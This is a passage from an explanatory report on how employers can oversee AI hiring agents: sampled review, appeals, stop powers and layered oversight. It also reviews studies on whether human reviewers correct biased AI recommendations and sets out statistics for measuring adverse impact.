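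An employer can estimate how many errors a reviewer notices by planting some. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a method that inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff are screening and gives them immediate feedback. An employer could add 20 invented applicants who were wrongly rejected. If the reviewer caught ten, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 50%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Planted cases also help with the difficulty of proving automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier raised, because the employer already knows the right decision.

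A second reader can also help. Under the "four-eyes principle", two people check the same decision, either one after the other or separately without knowing each other's view. If each independently notices half of the errors, together they notice 75%, and their chance of finding at least one error in 60 files rises to about 90%. But one reviewer who spent the same six hours on 120 files would have a 95% chance. A larger sample is therefore better for discovering that the agent makes mistakes, while a second reader better protects the people whose files are sampled. Two readers probably miss many of the same errors, so the second helps less than this calculation suggests.

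Finding an error shows that the agent makes mistakes, but not how often. Suppose a reviewer who notices every error finds three wrong rejections in the sample of 60. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 1% to 14%, or from 24 to 315 wrongly rejected people across the whole vacancy. Even if the reviewer found no errors, the rate could plausibly be almost 5%, or almost 10% if the reviewer notices only half of them. To estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points, the reviewer would have to read about 380 files, which takes 19 hours.

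A sample can easily miss rare faults. If the agent mishandled ten CVs because of an unusual file format, a sample of 60 would have about a 24% chance of including any of them. The sample would include only about 11 people rejected after the voice interview, so an employer worried about that stage should sample it separately.

The EDPS's checklist suggests a defined sampling rate, such as 10%, with samples covering both positive and negative outcomes. In the invented vacancy, 10% of rejections would be 226 files. For a small vacancy with 40 rejections, it would be only four files, which would have a 19% chance of including an error at the 5% error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the more general point that a percentage doesn't define a policy unless the organisation also knows how many cases people will review.

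Sampling does little for most rejected applicants. The EDPS points out that the review happens after the decision, when harm may already have occurred, and that errors affecting people outside the sample can go unnoticed. In the invented vacancy, a wrongly rejected person has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample of 60. To help wrongly rejected people outside the sample, the employer has to look for the cause of each error it finds and reopen every application that cause affected. The EDPS also recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low, and making sure the sample can reveal differences between groups.

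### Reviewing only the shortlist

At the end of the process, the recruiter sees the 136 finalists with their scores and interview transcripts. The recruiter can catch unqualified people the agent let through and correct a poor ranking, but never sees the files of people the agent wrongly rejected.

The quality of the shortlist doesn't show how many qualified applicants the agent rejected. Suppose all 136 finalists are well qualified. The agent may have passed along every qualified applicant, or it may have rejected another 113 and passed along only 55% of the 249 who were qualified. The recruiter sees 136 good candidates either way, so a hiring manager's satisfaction with the shortlist is poor evidence that the screening works.

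A recruiter who also had the applicant totals could notice that group B made up a third of applicants but only 26% of the shortlist. That gap would be a reason to investigate the earlier stages, but it wouldn't identify anyone the agent had wrongly rejected.

IMDA presents a case study of X0PA, a recruitment-software company that keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. X0PA trains its users to recognise that agents can misinterpret unusual career paths and may be less confident about people with little data on record. This training is useful, but those candidates may well get low scores, so users who open only the files at the top of the list will seldom have a chance to apply it.

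The manager in the ICO's example, who only glanced at the red scores, had the same habit. The regulator says meaningful involvement must extend to every candidate, not only high scorers.

### Appeals from applicants

An applicant who appeals can supply information that nobody else has. They may know that the connection failed during the voice interview or that the agent misread a foreign diploma. The reviewer can compare this account with the recording and the file, so appeals are a good way to catch factual errors in individual cases.

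Most applicants who could benefit from an appeal probably won't make one. According to the ICO, many employers already had procedures for contesting hiring decisions, but most of the privacy information it reviewed wasn't specific enough about automated decisions. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have less reason to ask for a human review.

Appeals also can't replace a random sample. If 45 people appeal and 20 turn out to be right, the employer can't conclude that 44% of all rejections were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. But repeated complaints about the same problem can reveal a fault that a small sample missed. The EDPS recommends several ways to collect such feedback, including anonymous reports of suspected errors or bias.

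An appeal can help an applicant get the job only if the employer answers it before filling the post. An employer that fills the post in two weeks but takes three to answer appeals will answer too late. Holding a few interview slots open until the appeal period ends would solve this, but it would slow hiring.

### A power to stop the agent

The person who can stop the agent sees totals, alerts and complaints rather than individual applications. They can act on a sudden fault that affects many people, such as an update that makes the agent misread employment dates. If the 2,400 applications arrive evenly over ten days, the agent rejects about 124 people a day at CV scoring, so a fault noticed after two days may have affected about 248 rejections. Stopping the agent prevents further faulty rejections but doesn't recall emails already sent. If the agent had held each rejection as a draft for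 two days, most of those 248 people would not yet have received theirs.

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can act on it. A slow, steady bias may never make a single day's results look alarming, and the person watching the totals can't tell whether the agent has treated an individual applicant wrongly.

A needless stop delays every applicant and leaves staff with a backlog, so employees may be afraid to order one. The EDPS's checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause or halt the entire system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. An employer could make the decision easier by allowing a partial stop, in which the agent sends no rejections but keeps booking meetings.

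### Dividing oversight between people

These checkpoints call for different skills. A recruiter who reads individual files can't easily notice a pattern across 2,400 applicants, and a technician who watches totals won't notice that an interview recording is unusable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues divide oversight into layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

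- **Real-time oversight** means correcting or stopping individual outputs before they cause harm.
- **Systemic oversight** means examining how the system behaves over many cases, then retraining it, redesigning it or changing the way people use it.
- **Compliance oversight** means enforcing legal and contractual obligations.

In every layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor again to see the effect. One person can work in more than one layer. Approval gates, referrals and shortlist reviews fit best in the real-time layer, and sampled review fits best in the systemic one. An appeal starts as an individual case, but compliance staff need to hear about it if it suggests discrimination.

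In Appendix B, Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to a system that scores recorded job interviews. One module transcribes the answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates the applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcription less accurate, especially if the applicant's first language isn't English, and this can lower the score.

The hiring manager oversees the system in real time, using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. In the systemic layer, a technician watches whether ratings shift for different groups and can issue a warning or stop the scoring module. Compliance officers decide whether the problems others report are fairness issues. They can also stop the module and propose solutions.

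The audio warning partly avoids the weakness of confidence-based referral. A scoring model may give a garbled transcript a high confidence score because it receives only the text. A separate measure of audio quality can alert the manager regardless of the model's confidence.

Writing out the roles also showed Gaube and colleagues that two designated overseers could each assume the other was dealing with a problem. The compliance officers in the example rely on reports from the other layers, so a problem that nobody reports may never reach them.

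The example is useful for assigning responsibilities but not for deciding how much review is enough. In the example, overseers use their training and discretion to decide when to intervene, with no numerical threshold, and they may miss problems because there are many applicants and little time. The framework came out of a seminar of researchers, who tested whether they could apply it to four fields but not whether it reduced harm. They caution that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact, in which case limits built in before deployment become more important.

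*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent, which can also be used to choose the amount of review. Evaluators run the agent on representative cases, find the cheapest oversight policy that meets set limits on reliability and risk, then test that policy unchanged on held-back cases. An employer could apply this method to past vacancies to compare a sample of 60 with referral of the least certain 10%. But it would first need to know which past rejections were wrong, which would take about 113 hours of reading for a vacancy as large as the invented one.

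### What a checkpoint needs in order to work

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need a way to override the system, the relevant information, the freedom to use their own judgement and a genuine intention to reduce risks for the people affected. The EDPS also says organisations are responsible for giving overseers enough time.

Poland's employment service shows why formal authority to override an algorithm is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much support each would get. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer that wants recruiters to disagree with its agent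 has to make sure their managers won't punish them for it.

A reviewer with full authority may still lack the time to review files properly. In the invented vacancy, reading every rejection would take one person about 16 seven-hour days. If the employer allowed two days, the reviewer would have 22 seconds per file. The EDPS's checklist suggests limiting the workload for each shift and assigning no other duties during oversight work. Targets can also weaken review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare-debt notices from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy.

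The information a reviewer needs depends on the error they are looking for. To check a CV rejection, they need the CV and the criteria as well as the score. For a voice interview, they also need the recording, because a transcription error can make a good answer look poor. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, which makes sense as long as the reviewer can still open the evidence behind each request.

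A reviewer's override has to change what happens to the applicant. If a reviewer reverses a rejection at CV scoring, the software should cancel the rejection email, reopen the application and invite the person to the chat stage. An employer can test this with an invented applicant. Under the EDPS's checklist, organisations should also record and analyse every override.

IMDA treats a low override rate or very fast responses as possible signs that reviewers are approving decisions without thinking. A low rate may also mean that the agent is usually right, which is another reason to test reviewers with planted errors. A high rate suggests a problem with the agent. According to the EDPS's checklist, an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. If reviewers had to reverse one rejection in five, for example, the employer should fix or withdraw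 the agent rather than hire more reviewers.

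## Do human reviewers correct a biased system?

A reviewer with the time, information and authority to overrule an agent may still agree with its biased decisions, or add their own bias when overruling it. The main studies of this in recruitment seem to contradict each other. Americans hired online for an experiment copied an AI's racial preferences almost exactly. Italian and German professionals ignored most of the AI's advice but still picked up some of its bias. Danish recruiters produced more gender-balanced lists than their AI did.

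### Lay reviewers copied the AI's racial preferences

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). All were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers chose these four candidates' CVs because other people had rated them about equal in quality beforehand. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

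Participants who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so each round showed which group they favoured. Everyone did the first round without AI. In the remaining three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral recommendations named one candidate from each group, while severely biased ones named only the two candidates from one group. For moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking similar CVs.

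The table shows how often participants favoured white candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model, with the AI's own rate in brackets.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (AI 50%) | 54% (AI 50%) |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% (AI 74%) | 70% (AI 77%) |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% (AI 100%) | 85% (AI 100%) |
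| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% (AI 26%) | 23% (AI 24%) |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% (AI 0%) | 14% (AI 0%) |

Under severe bias, participants sided with the AI in 85% to 91% of rounds. The often-quoted figure of 90% applies only to severe bias in well-paid jobs. Under moderate bias, participants' overall rates were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's, although this doesn't mean they agreed with it in every round.

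A low opinion of the AI's recommendations gave participants only limited protection from its bias. For well-paid jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI was severely biased against white candidates than when there was no AI. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may find a familiar bias easier to spot.

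The experiment's design made it easy to accept the AI's recommendations. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant with no strong preference could let the AI break the tie without passing over a better candidate. Each participant also saw only one severely biased round, in which the AI recommended two men of the same race, and two recommendations are too few to tell whether a system is biased. The experiment therefore shows that bias can get past reviewers who see nothing wrong with any single recommendation, but not that people knowingly accept discrimination or would pick a clearly weaker candidate on the AI's advice.

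### Professionals ignored most of the advice but absorbed some of the bias

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 real people who had done timed sums and played a lending game. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, using the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more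 sums. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but did not follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

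Without AI, HR staff hired people who had solved 59 sums on average, about the same as applicants picked at random. With either AI, the average was 60. If staff had always followed the AI, it would have been 65 with the generic version and 61 with the fair one.

Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that with the generic AI, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. But in the detailed results of their longer report, the change was smaller overall, with a reversal among male participants. In both accounts, the generic AI shifted choices towards men.

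The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI took no account of nationality, but German participants who used it were still biased against Italians.

Reviewers can disagree with an AI in nearly half of all cases and still pass on some of its bias. Suppose the AI strongly recommends one applicant in each of 1,000 pairs. If reviewers choose that applicant 55% of the time instead of 50%, the AI's recommended applicants gain 50 places. If its recommendations favour men, men get more of those places.

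Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, and neither kind of AI changed the size of this effect. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

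The task was quite different from ordinary hiring. Participants saw six facts about each applicant instead of a CV, and had to guess who was good at arithmetic. Experienced recruiters might do better when judging people for a familiar job.

### Danish recruiters improved on the AI's list

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied real recruitment rather than an experiment, using 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each job, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 candidates. An AI system first offers a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can review before searching the database or skip. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, gender and dates of birth.

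To measure gender parity, Kaya and Bogers divide the share of women in the database who are on a list by the share of men who are. If recruiters contacted 10 of every 1,000 men and 8 of every 1,000 women, the value would be 0.8. A value of 1 means parity, and a lower value means women are less likely than men to be chosen. The calculation resembles the impact ratio, but men are always the comparison group and the pool is everyone with a CV online, not just people who applied.

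| How candidates were chosen | Parity |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top candidates, as many as the recruiter contacted) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone, after skipping the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters and AI together | 0.854 |
| Candidates they contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The last two rows split the combined result into its two stages. In the jobs where recruiters used the list, the AI's top candidates had a parity of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had 0.791. The recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the AI's choices and full parity. Their own searches then produced an even more balanced group.

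Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list of candidates, often based on the job's industry and apparent difficulty. The 37,070 jobs where they used the list may therefore differ from the 21,695 where they skipped it. The AI's top candidates had a parity of 0.710 in the first group and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the second. So the AI's candidates were already more balanced, by about 0.03, in the jobs where recruiters used the list.

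That difference could account for much of the advantage of combined work over recruiters alone, which is 0.041 by the averages in the table (Kaya and Bogers give 0.063 in their text). The study is therefore weak evidence that seeing the AI's list makes recruiters fairer, but better evidence that recruiters improve on the list, because that comparison uses the same jobs.

A parity of 1 is also not necessarily fair, because the pool includes everyone with a CV online, qualified or not. A recruiter looking for electricians would contact few women even without bias, because most electricians are men. When Kaya and Bogers compared women and men within each job category, recruiters still contacted women at a lower rate in about 85% of the 87 categories. But this comparison doesn't adjust for qualifications either.

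It is unclear how recruiters could correct a gender imbalance without seeing anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. Alternatively, the AI may have overlooked good candidates who were women, and recruiters may have found some of them by looking for good candidates. Closer reading may have helped. Among recruiters working without the AI, parity was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose details they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted.

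### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | Identity | Material for each decision | Could they search for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Lay people | Names and memberships shown | Five CVs in four minutes | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Gender and nationality shown | Two applicants, six facts each | No |
| Kaya and Bogers | Professional recruiters | Names and gender hidden | About 106 CVs viewed and 24 opened per job | Yes |

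The difference between 90% and 55% probably has a lot to do with whether people had a reason to disagree with the AI. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among equally good candidates, with about a minute for each qualified CV. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education and income. They had also just stated which characteristics they preferred and seen a summary of their answers, which gave them a basis for overruling the AI.

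Professional experience seems a less likely explanation. In the American experiment, hiring experience did not help predict whom participants chose, though few had much. The European professionals resisted the AI more, but they chose no better than chance, so their resistance doesn't seem to come from expertise.

Unlike both groups, the Danish recruiters at Jobindex could search the whole database if they found the list unconvincing, and those searches produced the most balanced results. Participants who disliked the AI's choice among five CVs could only pick from the same five.

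Hiding names stops reviewers from acting directly on gender or racial bias, but it also makes it harder for them to notice that the AI favours one group. The Danish results suggest that reviewers can still reduce an imbalance they can't see. But none of the three studies varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement each condition explains.

### Recruiters overestimate their own control

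For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text). Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but they also described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise the interviews. A recruiter in this position may personally decide on every candidate but still rely on criteria and evidence the AI has selected.

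One recruiter used an agent to screen CVs and moved the 15% it approved to the next interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because the bot did only what she told it. Another saw no need to double-check the candidates her AI filter removed. A third said people rarely opened the transcripts behind the AI's interview summaries. If a summary leaves out a good answer, a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it.

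Some recruiters no longer trusted applications, because candidates also use AI to polish them, so they relied on gut feeling and "vibe checks" instead. Such independent judgment could make bias worse, since a feeling that someone fits the company's culture can easily reflect the recruiter's own background.

The researchers contacted 560 people and interviewed only users of generative AI, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's decisions were biased. In the European experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it, which is another reason to distrust what reviewers say about themselves. Participants also rated the generic AI as fair as the fair one, despite the experimenters' warning.

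Concern about inattentive reviewers predates AI hiring agents. In a 2022 experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs each. Those with a better AI made less effort and were less accurate than those with a weaker one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates accuracy as 74.4% with the better AI, 75.4% with the weaker one and 72.3% with none. He doubts that the small difference between the two AI groups would replicate, but is more confident about the drop in effort. The better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so overruling it lowered accuracy on average. The experiment did not measure bias, and an AI that is right in most cases can still make most of its mistakes about one group.

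### What carries over to an agent's finished work

In the three studies that measured bias, people saw the AI's suggestions before they decided. A reviewer of a hiring agent may instead see a decision the agent has already carried out. To overrule it, the reviewer has to reopen a file and perhaps withdraw a rejection, which probably makes reviewers more reluctant to disagree.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Interviews led by the AI produced 12% more job offers. But human recruiters assessed every interview and made every hiring decision, so they used material the AI had gathered but had no AI verdict to correct.

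The American experiment is most relevant to an approval gate, where a reviewer who reads files one at a time can easily miss a pattern. Reading each file more carefully wouldn't solve this, because each decision to agree with the agent about a borderline applicant can be reasonable on its own.

The Danish study is more relevant to the recruiter who receives the shortlist. The list includes 36 applicants from group B, but would include 50 if they passed at group A's rate. If the recruiter narrowed this gap by the same proportion as the recruiters at Jobindex did when choosing from the AI's list, about four of the 14 missing applicants would be added back. This estimate is rough because the Danish figures compare people in a database, not applicants for one job. The recruiter would also have to search the rejected applications to find those four.

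When people review a sample of the agent's decisions, the results support hiding its verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about half the time without AI, but followed the AI's preferences once they saw them. Hiding the verdict would remove that influence but not the reviewer's own bias, which was present in the European experiment even without AI.

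### Which interventions have measured effects?

Wilson and colleagues studied the effect of taking an implicit association test, which some employers already use in bias training. The test measures how quickly people pair ideas, in this case racial groups and high or low status. Participants who took it before choosing candidates were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs than those who took it afterwards. For Asian candidates, the main change was that participants favoured them for poorly paid jobs about 13 points less often.

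The order of the tasks and job status had a statistically significant interaction, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The estimates also average over all rounds, including those without AI, so they don't show that the test helped people resist a biased system. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. An employer could reasonably try such an exercise, but shouldn't count on it to correct a biased agent.

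Changing the AI had a clearer effect. In the European experiment, participants' preference for women disappeared when they used the version without gender and nationality. However, the hiring model's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, and the change did not reduce German participants' bias against Italians.

Warning reviewers about bias doesn't seem to be enough. The European professionals knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but still followed it as often as the fair one. Every user of the generic AI was warned, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed it more without a warning. Wilson and colleagues cite another experiment, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. Showing reviewers group totals or examples of the bias may work better than a general warning, but this still needs to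 be tested.

The Danish results favour letting reviewers search for other candidates, although the evidence is weaker because recruiters decided when to use the AI. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) also recommends guidance on when to override, feedback to reviewers about their own decisions and continuous monitoring of outcomes. These proposals are sensible, but the Centre's experiment did not test any of them.

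An employer could run its own test by randomly dividing a sample of the agent's rejections into two sets, showing reviewers the agent's verdict for only one set, and comparing how often they would reverse the rejection. If reviewers reversed 2% of rejections when they saw the verdict and 6% when they didn't, the employer would need about 370 files in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes a file, reviewing them would take 37 hours. Checking whether the effect differed between groups A and B would take considerably longer.

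## How is bias in an agent's decisions measured?

An employer has to measure bias across many decisions, because reviewers who read files one at a time can miss a pattern. It can compare outcomes for real applicants from each group, or give the agent pairs of CVs that differ in one feature and check whether the decision changes.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

The impact ratio shows how large a difference is:

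> impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In the hypothetical vacancy, 45% of group B and 50% of group A pass CV scoring, so group B's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90.

The ratio doesn't show whether luck could explain the difference. If an employer has four applicants from each group and passes two from one and one from the other, the ratio is 0.5, but a single decision accounts for all of it. The pooled two-proportion z-test divides the difference between the two rates by the difference that chance would typically produce:

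> z = (a − b) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n)]

Here a and b are the selection rates of groups A and B, m and n are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined. If the agent treated the groups alike, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call the difference in selection rates significant when z is outside that range.

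At CV scoring, p is 1,160 ÷ 2,400, or 0.483. The square root comes to 0.0216, so z is 0.05 ÷ 0.0216, or about 2.31. The same calculation for the other stages gives:

| Stage | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV scoring | 800 of 1,600 (50%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.90 | 2.31 |
| Chat screening | 400 of 800 (50%) | 162 of 360 (45%) | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| Voice interview | 100 of 400 (25%) | 36 of 162 (22.2%) | 0.89 | 0.70 |
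| Whole process | 100 of 1,600 (6.25%) | 36 of 800 (4.5%) | 0.72 | 1.75 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it because the stages' ratios multiply to 0.72 (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.89). Three stages that each just passed at 0.80 would give an overall ratio of 0.51. A vendor that supplies only the chat screening could therefore truthfully report a pass while the employer's whole process fails.

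The ranking of finalists also counts as a stage if the recruiter stops reading at number 40. Suppose the top 40 contains 31 people from group A and 9 from group B. The ranking has an impact ratio of 0.81 and passes, but the impact ratio from application to being read by a person falls to 0.58.

The z-test leads to almost the opposite conclusion from the ratio. The ratio for CV scoring is only mildly unequal, but the difference is statistically significant because the test covers 2,400 decisions, nearly half of them passes. The whole process has a much worse ratio, 0.72, but only 136 people got through, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.50 to 1.04. With the same selection rates, the difference would have become significant at slightly over 3,000 applicants.

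The end-to-end test discards most of the evidence in this vacancy, but a Mantel-Haenszel test keeps it by adding up the shortfall at each stage. This reveals a disparity that an employer would miss by looking only for cases with both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z. If passes had gone to the groups in proportion to their numbers, about 387 people from group B would have passed CV scoring (360 did), 174 of those who reached the chat would have passed it (162 did), and 39 would have passed the interview (36 did). The total shortfall is 42 passes, which gives a z of 2.87. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.4% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of the shortfall arises at CV scoring, so that is the first stage to investigate.

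These measurements require the employer to record how many people from each group entered and left every stage, because percentages alone are not enough. The vendor's software has to be able to export those numbers.

Comparing many groups can exaggerate bias, because the highest of several rates is partly high by chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they made a version of this mistake in an early draft. They tested how models score identical profiles under names from six groups, then compared the gap between the highest and lowest group with the difference between two repeated runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial disparity. They later proved that it would be about 2.25 times as large even if the model treated all six groups alike. For the same reason, an impact ratio that uses the highest of six small groups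 as its reference will look worse than it should.

### What 4.2 million real applications showed

Researchers rarely see a vendor's real decisions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained those of pymetrics, whose software scores people on how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and the rest were unlikely to advance.

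With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, which is the rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants, is 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had published the same result earlier.

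The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines do. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also significant. By that standard, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%, showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the highest group's rate in the affected positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

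Pooling can hide this because differences in opposite directions cancel. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. The tool passes 50% of group A for both kinds, but 70% of group B for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs. Both groups have an overall pass rate of 50%, so the pooled ratio is 1.0, but group B's ratio in finance is 0.6.

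Pooling groups of people can hide differences, just as pooling jobs can. In data split by both race and gender, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. An employer that compares men with women, and then each race with the others, could miss that adverse impact.

Pymetrics had tried to prevent such differences by removing bias from every model before use. Outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been trained with a constraint to do this. A likely explanation for the differences is that the people who later applied differed from those in the training data. Whatever the cause, checking the models during development did not rule out differences in use.

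Adverse impact does not prove unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job or of how accurately the models predicted it. Their data cover only December 2018 to December 2022. The models were fixed formulas that scored games and did not read CVs or talk to anyone, so the 10.6% can't serve as an estimate for today's hiring agents. The same arithmetic should still apply to those agents, so one vendor's average is a poor guide to any one vacancy.

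### Allowing for hundreds of tests

Testing 772 positions at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 39 significant differences by chance even if every model were fair, and some of those would also have a low ratio. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions it flags. Without it, they would have reported 136 positions (17.6%) instead of 82.

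The correction starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were treated alike. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% times its place in the order, divided by the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that result and all earlier ones as significant.

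In the invented vacancy, the p-values for the three stages are 0.021, 0.115 and 0.486, and their limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.050. Each p-value is above its limit, so even the difference at CV scoring is no longer significant once the employer allows for testing three stages.

That is a reason to be careful with the correction. It suits researchers measuring how common adverse impact is, because false alarms would inflate their estimate. For an employer deciding whether to investigate its own agent, missing a real problem is worse than a false alarm, which takes some staff time. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the US regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

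### When most applicants don't state their race

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Some employers didn't let pymetrics ask for it, and the researchers had no names to guess it from. They expect their results to understate the problem, because they could not count affected people who hadn't stated their race and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated theirs.

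Missing data weaken any test. If only 40% of applicants for the invented vacancy stated their group, and the selection rates stayed the same, z at CV scoring would fall from 2.31 to 1.46 and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

Missing answers distort the measurement more if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of applicants state their group, except that successful applicants from group B are more willing to answer, and 20 of the 36 do. The employer would then see 40 of 640 people pass from group A and 20 of about 326 from group B. The ratio of pass rates would appear to be 0.98 when it is really 0.72. Collecting the answers at the start, before anyone knows the outcome, prevents this error. Storing them where the agent can't read them also keeps it from using them in its decisions.

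### Rejected by every employer at once

An impact ratio compares groups, but a shared vendor can also affect individuals, because a person who applies to many employers with similar software may be screened out by all of them. Among people who applied to four pymetrics-screened positions, 10% were not recommended for any. Among the 522 people who applied to ten, 4%, or only about 20 people, were not recommended for any. Most applicants in the data (84%) applied just once.

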